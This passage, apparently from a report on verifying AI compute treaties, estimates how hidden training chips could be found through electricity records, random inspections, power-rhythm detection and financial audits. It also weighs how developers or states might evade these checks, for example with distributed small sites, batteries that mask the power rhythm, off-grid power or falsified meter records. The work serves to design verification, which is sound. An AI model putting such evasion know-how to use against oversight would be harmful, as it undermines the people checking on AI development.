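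Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, finding nothing distinctive about the power use of even a 100-H100e site. The two studies disagree mainly because they assume different evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the size of the load, whereas Parshall also uses hourly or 15-minute readings, which about 85% of American commercial meters can record. A verifier without those readings should expect the more pessimistic result.

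### How a Canadian utility found stolen power

British Columbia has already dealt with thousands of hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall's account of the case, in an AI-written appendix, estimates from police files that around 4,000 sites were involved, each drawing 20–40 kilowatts. BC Hydro installed smart meters, searched the readings for anomalies and sent out investigators. BC Hydro says the program cut theft by more than 80%.

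Part of the program was an energy balance, which compares the power entering a local line with the total on its customers' meters. If more goes in than the meters record, and normal losses in the wires don't explain the difference, somebody is probably stealing power. The balance explains little of the decline in theft, which began in 2012. BC Hydro started adding the line measurements only in October 2014, after it had introduced smart meters and begun analyzing their readings.

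An energy balance would also miss any site that pays for its power, because that power counts as both supplied and billed. BC Hydro had a financial reason to search for growers who stole power, but would not have had one to search for a customer who paid on time. Even an 80% reduction in theft leaves about 170 gigawatt-hours a year, which could run about 750 sites with 16 H100s each. That is several times as many sites as Parshall thinks a 10^26 FLOP run would need.

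### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A careful developer would put its chips inside a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the extra load if the host's average use was at least five times the site's. A 26-kilowatt site would then need a host averaging about 130 kilowatts, and the United States has roughly 235,000 of those. Electricity records can identify the possible hosts but not which of them have hidden chips, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample.

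By the same reasoning as for spot-checks of a registry, if *S* of *N* possible hosts have a hidden site and inspectors visit *k* of them, all the sites escape with a probability of about (1 − k/N)^S. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)).

Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator with 1-gigabit connections and found that a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 131 sites. With 235,000 possible hosts, *k* is about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

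| Size of run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year | Sites with 128 chips | Inspections a year | Sites with 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites and inspectors have to find only one, as are runs on larger sites, because few businesses use enough power to hide them. The hardest case is a small run on small sites. A verifier whose compute threshold *T* is 10^25 FLOP would need about 24,000 inspections a year, nearly as many as OSHA makes. Thirteen sites could also generate 10^25 FLOP worth of synthetic text for an attested run, so this case matters even to a verifier who isn't worried about small models.

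The table assumes that inspectors know the size of the sites and therefore which hosts to consider. If they don't, they also have to consider small sites inside very large businesses. Parshall then estimates about 6,750 inspections a year for a 10^26 FLOP run and 40,000 for a 10^25 FLOP run.

Even with a 95% chance of finding a site within two years, inspectors may find it late. At 2,650 inspections a year, they have about a 78% chance of finding one in the first year. To have a 95% chance before the run is a quarter finished, they would need to make about 10,600 inspections a year. Finding one site might not stop the run, since newer versions of DiLoCo can continue when they lose a site. Rahman therefore suggests coordinating inspections across the suspected network.

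Finishing the run sooner would not help the developer much. The two-year limit comes from calculating how long a run can last before a later one, with better chips and methods, overtakes it. It assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. At recent rates of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months, so the developer would need more than five times as many sites. Inspectors would have less time but more sites to find, so the number of inspections per year would stay about the same.

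Each site also adds people who could report it. Parshall expects about one hands-on repair per site per year, so one or two technicians could look after 131 sites if the sites were close together. But each host would need at least one person who knew about the chips. If there were one such person per site, each with an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 73% chance of at least one report within two years.

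### How the estimate changes with its assumptions

For a 10^26 FLOP run on 16-chip sites, 2,650 inspections a year is the result under one set of assumptions. Changing them one at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Parshall's main case | 2,650 |
| A visit to the right host finds the chips only half the time | 5,300 |
| As above, and the electricity screen misses some sites in smaller businesses | About 10,000 |
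| Each site needs only 15 kilowatts | About 4,000 |
| Sites obey the treaty's memory limit | 1,170 |
| The run needs Rahman's 4,706 sites | 75 |
| Inspectors have no usable electricity records | 67,000 |

*Imperfect inspections.* An owner could disguise the racks or remove the chips before inspectors arrive. Parshall has no data on how often this would work, so the 50% is only an illustration. Parshall's main case also assumes that electricity records always reveal a site that uses more than a fifth as much power as its host. But a very simple screen that Parshall tested, which looked for a lasting 20% rise in monthly energy use, missed 17–26% of such sites. Adding those hosts to the search nearly doubles the number of inspections. A better screen should miss fewer sites, but nobody has measured one. For a 10^25 FLOP run, imperfect visits and this screen together would raise the number of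 inspections to about 90,000 a year.

More efficient chips need less power, so a developer could hide the sites in smaller businesses, of which there are more. Some of Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell servers would need only about 15 kilowatts for 16 H100e. Interpolating between Parshall's building counts suggests around 360,000 possible hosts at that power level. Even more efficient chips would enlarge the search further.

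Rahman's estimate of the number of sites needed for a 10^26 FLOP run is 36 times Parshall's. Rahman assumes slower connections and larger losses from averaging many copies. No experiment has come close to settling which estimate is right at this scale, but Parshall's is safer for planning inspections. Even if splitting a run wasted nothing, the developer would need 124 sites, so better algorithms could raise the number of inspections only to about 2,800.

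Parshall leaves out off-grid power, which could defeat the whole method. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a relatively straightforward way to hide a site of any size, and note that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators may make it look normal. A 26-kilowatt diesel generator running all year would burn very roughly 70,000 litres of fuel, so it would need regular deliveries. Solar panels with batteries would avoid the deliveries but would be visible from above. Verifiers could look for fuel deliveries and solar panels, but nobody has estimated how many sites they would find.

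All these building counts are from the United States. Some grid companies in other countries also have useful data. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* describes half-hourly figures from UK Power Networks for 96 data centers. But those are known sites, and a search for hidden ones would need similar readings for ordinary businesses. A developer could also put its sites in a country that does not share its meter data.

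### Recognizing training from its rhythm

Electricity records would be more useful if they showed what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for recognizing training from a data center's total power draw. Chips that train together draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, a cycle that repeats about once a second in a large run. The frequency of this cycle drifts as chips overheat or connections slow down, so the method finds the strong frequencies in overlapping 16-second pieces of the recording and looks for one that changes only gradually from piece to piece.

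In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was greatly varying how much work the chips did between exchanges. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. After a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of these runs, using a rule designed to flag about one honest data center in 1,000. In an experiment with a small model, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93%. If this also holds for large models, disguising a 10^26 FLOP run would take nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

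All the power readings were simulated, and the simulation left out a simple countermeasure. A large enough battery could charge during each exchange and discharge during each calculation, so the meter would record a steady load. The verifier would then need a meter between the battery and the chips. Other machines with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms.

This method is best suited to a declared data center whose owner says it only serves customers. It would not reveal chips there that were generating synthetic text for a training run, because that work looks like serving customers.

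For now, a hidden small site's average load is a more practical clue than the rhythm of its power use, which is harder to detect. In the three training jobs that Parshall examined, power rose and fell every 10 to 16 seconds, more slowly than the rhythms Kimpson and colleagues searched for. Parshall added these patterns to real recordings from a California campus. When the simulated site drew power from only one of the supply's three live wires, a detector found it in almost every hour. When it drew evenly from all three, as an electrician could arrange, other loads usually hid the pattern. The detector was set to allow about one false alarm per line per day, which would mean 6 million a month across 200,000 American power lines.

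### When the state is the suspect

Parshall's conclusion applies only where the verifier can trust the meters and grid records. A government hiding a program could lower a host's recorded use by 26 kilowatts and change the local line's reading to match, and the energy balance would still look right. National totals would not reveal the change, because the 131 sites together use about 3.4 megawatts, while the uncertainty in Britain's annual accounts of distribution losses is 0.15–0.3% of the power supplied, or tens of megawatts.

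Foreign inspectors could install their own meters at random businesses and compare the readings with the official records. With 131 false records among 235,000 (0.056%), they would need to check about 5,300 businesses for a 95% chance of finding a false one, as many as if they inspected for chips directly. If they rejected the records altogether and drew from all 5.9 million commercial buildings, they would need the 67,000 inspections a year in the table. The government could still keep its chips on military bases that inspectors have no right to enter.

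A state also has less reason to split its chips into tiny sites. One building with 2,048 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run within two years. It would draw about 3.3 megawatts, which a state could supply from its own generators and which is well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centers. Fewer people would need to know about one building than about 131 small sites. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, and rates both chip registries with location checks and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against states. Electricity records can make a hidden network of small sites risky for a private developer to run, but if a government controls the grid, the verifier has to rely mainly on its count of the chips and on foreign intelligence.

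## Calculating how much hidden compute could remain

Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP over the 90 days to 31 March 2027, using only attested chips. The run would have used twice as much compute as Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. The training record has passed its checks, so the verifier is mainly worried that chips outside the record contributed. The verifier has decided that such a contribution matters if it exceeds a tenth of the run, so *T* is 10^26 FLOP.

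The verifier must also decide what counts as help. In this example, weight updates, synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts count, but experiments do not. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments counted, a developer's ordinary research could exceed *T* even if the developer hid nothing.

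### Converting chips into FLOP

To work out how much a group of chips could have done, the verifier multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, a million H100e running for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) could do

10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

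That is three times the declared run. A million is also roughly the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain without a known owner after a search of public sources. Public counting alone therefore cannot support the developer's claim, and other reasonable assumptions lead to the same conclusion:

| Speed | Utilization | Time | What 1 million H100e could do |
|---|---|---|---|
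| 16-bit | 20% | 90 days | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 16-bit | 40% | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 40% | 90 days | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 16-bit | 40% | 1 year | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |

Under the second row's assumptions, 325,000 H100e could match the whole run and 32,500 could reach *T*, so the verifier has to reduce the million by a factor of about 30.

Estimates of chip count can easily be misread because they depend on whether they use the chip's 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Parshall's figure of 20,000 H100s for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP assumes 8-bit speed and 40% utilization. At 16-bit speed and the same utilization, the run would need nearly 40,000 H100s.

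The figure of one million H100e with no known owner comes from a count of chips sold by the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million H100e. If the same share of the 45 million sold by the end of 2026 has no known owner, the figure is now about 2.2 million. A year-old count is therefore of little use for a run that has just finished.

### An auditor facing one company

A company can only use chips that it owns, rents or borrows, which rules out most of the million. But outsiders cannot measure one company's chips precisely enough either. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Chips equal to that difference could perform 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The range for SpaceXAI is much narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000 H100e, but chips equal to the difference could still perform more than four times *T*.

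Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute in two ways, getting 1.74 million H100e from the company's disclosed power capacity and 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending. The results are impressively close for outside estimates, but the difference of 100,000 H100e could still do three times *T* in 90 days.

An auditor with access to the company's contracts and bank records can do much better, because hidden chips cost money. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, which is within the range that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic's cloud costs in 2024, those hours would cost $140 million. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so an auditor of a company that size would have to account for about 98% of its cloud spending to rule out *T*.

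Suppose the developer in the example rents 1.2 million H100e, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic at the end of 2025. The attested run used 325,000 of them, which leaves 875,000 that did not attest.

| Possible source of help | H100e before checks | Result of the audit | H100e left | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's other rented chips | 875,000 (assumed) | Records explain 98% of their work (assumed) | 17,500 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
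| Chips rented off the books | 1 million (published, rough) | At most $50 million of spending is unexplained (assumed) | 11,600 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Chips lent free by another company | More than 10 million (published, rough) | Cloud companies state that they lent none (assumed true) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 29,100 | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The total is just below *T*, so on these assumptions the auditor could accept the claim for the 90 days of the run. But if the records accounted for only 97% of the work on the other rented chips instead of 98%, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the claim would fail.

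The zero for borrowed chips is the weakest entry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. A partner that lent 0.3% of the other 12 million could push the developer past *T*, and no payment would appear in the developer's accounts. The auditor cannot check for such a loan, so the finding has to state the assumption that no chips were borrowed.

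Cloud companies also use chips to run developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI says that whether it counts these chips may change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%. For the developer in the example, that is 120,000 to 300,000 H100e. The chips already hold the developer's models and could generate training text with those models, so the auditor should include the chips among the 875,000.

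Synthetic data can be generated before the run, so the auditor should probably cover the whole year to 31 March. If 17,500 H100e went unexplained all year, they could have done 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding $50 million of off-the-books rental brings the total to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the declared run. Covering the year therefore requires a stricter audit than the one that suffices for the 90 days.

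Combining limits lowers the confidence the auditor can claim in the total. Suppose the auditor is 95% confident in the 98% figure and 95% confident in the $50 million limit. Each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed 10%. The auditor can then be at least 90% confident in the total, even if the same dishonest accountant produced the evidence for both. A third limit at 95% would lower this to 85%.

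### A state facing a rival

A rival government can forge invoices and order its cloud companies to lend chips, so spending records are of little use. The verifying state has to base its estimate on the chips themselves. Suppose the rival has declared 4.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about a tenth of the world total, and a treaty provides for a registry, location checks and inspections.

| Step | Assumption | H100e left |
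|---|---|---|
| Public count | No known owner (published, rough) | 1,000,000 |
| Reach | The rival could have obtained half of them (assumed) | 500,000 |
| Registry | Owners and sales records supply addresses for 400,000, which nobody has checked yet (assumed) | 500,000 |
| Location checks | 390,000 answer from the right region, and their sites come under monitoring (assumed) | 110,000 |
| Inspections | Inspectors find 50,000 of the others in warehouses and small data centers (assumed) | 60,000 |
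| Declared data centers | Monitors fail to explain 1% of the work done by 4.5 million H100e (assumed) | 105,000 |

Half a million is a reasonable guess for how many chips the rival could obtain, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The registry doesn't lower the count of hidden chips by itself, but the verifier needs it for the location checks. The last step adds chips to the count because declared machines can do undeclared work.

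The remaining 105,000 H100e could do 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 1.3 × 10^27 in a year, which is more than the whole declared run. Finding every hidden site would not solve the problem, because the unexplained 1% at declared data centers amounts to 45,000 H100e, which could do 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. In a stock of 4.5 million, even 1% is enough to exceed *T*. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that tracking a very large percentage of existing chips would leave little room to hide any, which may still be true for someone planning a large secret run.

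Satellites narrow the estimate only slightly, because the rival could conceal the 60,000 hidden H100e from them or split the chips among ten or more small sites. Splitting them would put the rival at very little disadvantage if the chips only generated text.

These assumptions may well be too favorable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has studied how much computing China could hide from a proposed US–China deal. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent effort that began a year before the deal could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The project says it remains very uncertain about the subject. For a world total of 45 million H100e, that range is 45,000 to 630,000 H100e. Even the low end, which is close to the 60,000 in the table, could exceed *T* in 90 days.

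Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the same work as finding 98.5% of existing chips and leaving the US confident that at least 98.5% of China's are monitored. If the project's percentages instead refer to the world's computing, its 1.4% would be about 14% of China's chips, because about 10% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in China. A verifier who read the figure as 1.4% of China's chips would underestimate the hidden stock tenfold.

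The AI Futures Project considers its remainder of hidden compute tolerable because it calculates that a secret project with so little would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even if that is right, a stock of chips too small to gain that advantage can still perform more computation than one declared training run, so the calculation does not rule out a contribution from unattested chips to that run.

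### Combining the chances of detection

The tables show how much work hidden chips could have done. They do not show how likely it is that the verifier would have noticed the chips. If several methods could each expose the same hidden site, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose satellites, whistleblowers and electricity records each independently have a 50% chance of exposing the rival's hidden chips. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The calculation should include only methods that could detect the same violation. For example, a perfect monitor inside declared data centers would add nothing to the chance of finding an undeclared one.

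The formula overstates the chance of detection when one cause can defeat several methods. A government that controls the records can falsify the meter readings, choose loyal staff and hide the cooling equipment. Suppose the verifier thinks the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each method has a 10% chance of catching a careful rival and a 90% chance of catching a careless one, so the average is still 50%.

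| | Each method | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Methods independent | 50% | 87.5% |
| Careless rival | 90% | 99.9% |
| Careful rival | 10% | 27% |
| Average of the two rivals | 50% | 64% |

The methods work as well on average as before, but the chance that at least one of them detects hidden compute has fallen from 87.5% to 64%. Against the rival that matters most, it is only 27%. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That is a fair description of the technical layers, but it is less convincing for whistleblower programs and interviews, because a government can weaken both by selecting and intimidating its staff.

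The verifier can group methods that a single action could defeat, count only the best method in each group, and multiply those methods' chances of missing hidden compute. This avoids treating methods that share a weakness as independent evidence, but the verifier still has to estimate each chance against a careful rival.

A detection chance is also not the same as confidence that nothing is hidden. That depends on how suspicious the verifier was to begin with. If *q* is the initial chance that the rival is hiding chips and the search finds nothing, the chance becomes

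q(1 − P) ÷ [q(1 − P) + 1 − q].

Assume a 20% probability that the training run used hidden compute. If a search with an 87.5% chance of detecting such compute finds nothing, that probability falls to 3%. If the search has only a 27% chance of detecting it, the probability falls to about 15%. A verifier who needs to be 90% confident that there was no hidden compute could therefore accept only the first result. Wrongly treating the search methods as independent could make a failed verification look successful.

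### When evasion pays

A verifier might not need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat if the cheat has enough to lose. Parshall takes a simple condition for this from Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton John Canty's book on data verification. A prover who escapes detection keeps the gain, and one who is caught pays the penalty. Evasion is worthwhile only if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

Suppose hidden chips would earn the developer an extra $1 billion, and getting caught would cost it $4 billion in fines and lost contracts. Evasion pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, so even a 27% chance would deter this company.

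A state may value a lead in AI far more than it fears sanctions. If the gain is worth three times the penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 75%. The 87.5% from the independence formula would deter this state, but the more realistic 64% would not. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection the prover expects, and a careful government that knows how well it has hidden its chips may expect 27% or less.

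The condition also assumes that a prover who gets caught loses the whole gain. This is optimistic, because inspectors may find the chips after the model is finished. If the state in the example could keep half the gain after discovery, it would keep 1.5 and lose 1 to the penalty. It would still gain 0.5 even if it were certain to be caught, so no amount of inspection would deter it. Its rivals would have to raise the penalty or find the chips sooner.

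Where the risk of detection can deter cheating, a higher target for the chance of detection may be practical. For the random inspections in Parshall's study, raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many visits. Parshall recommends a higher target when the prover expects a large benefit from the model.

### Wording the finding

Calculation cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. According to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks, the inspection numbers each side proposed in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

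A verifier should therefore report the threshold its evidence supports, even if it is higher than the one it was asked to test. Reporting a higher threshold does not amount to accusing anyone of hiding compute. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence request clarification and investigate specific points before demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause.

For the company in the worked case, the finding for the full year could read:

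> The auditor is at least 90% confident that unattested chips contributed less than 3 × 10^26 FLOP to the declared training run of 10^27 FLOP. The evidence does not support the requested threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The finding covers the 12 months to 31 March 2027 and includes weight updates, synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts, but not experiments. It assumes that unattested chips averaged no more than 40% of their rated 16-bit speed and that hidden computing cost at least $2 per H100-hour. The auditor is 95% confident that the developer's records explain at least 98% of the work done on its other rented chips, and 95% confident that no more than $50 million of its spending could have paid for hidden computing. Cloud companies stated that they lent the developer no chips, but the auditor had no right to inspect their data centers, and the 90% figure does not account for the possibility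 that these statements are false.
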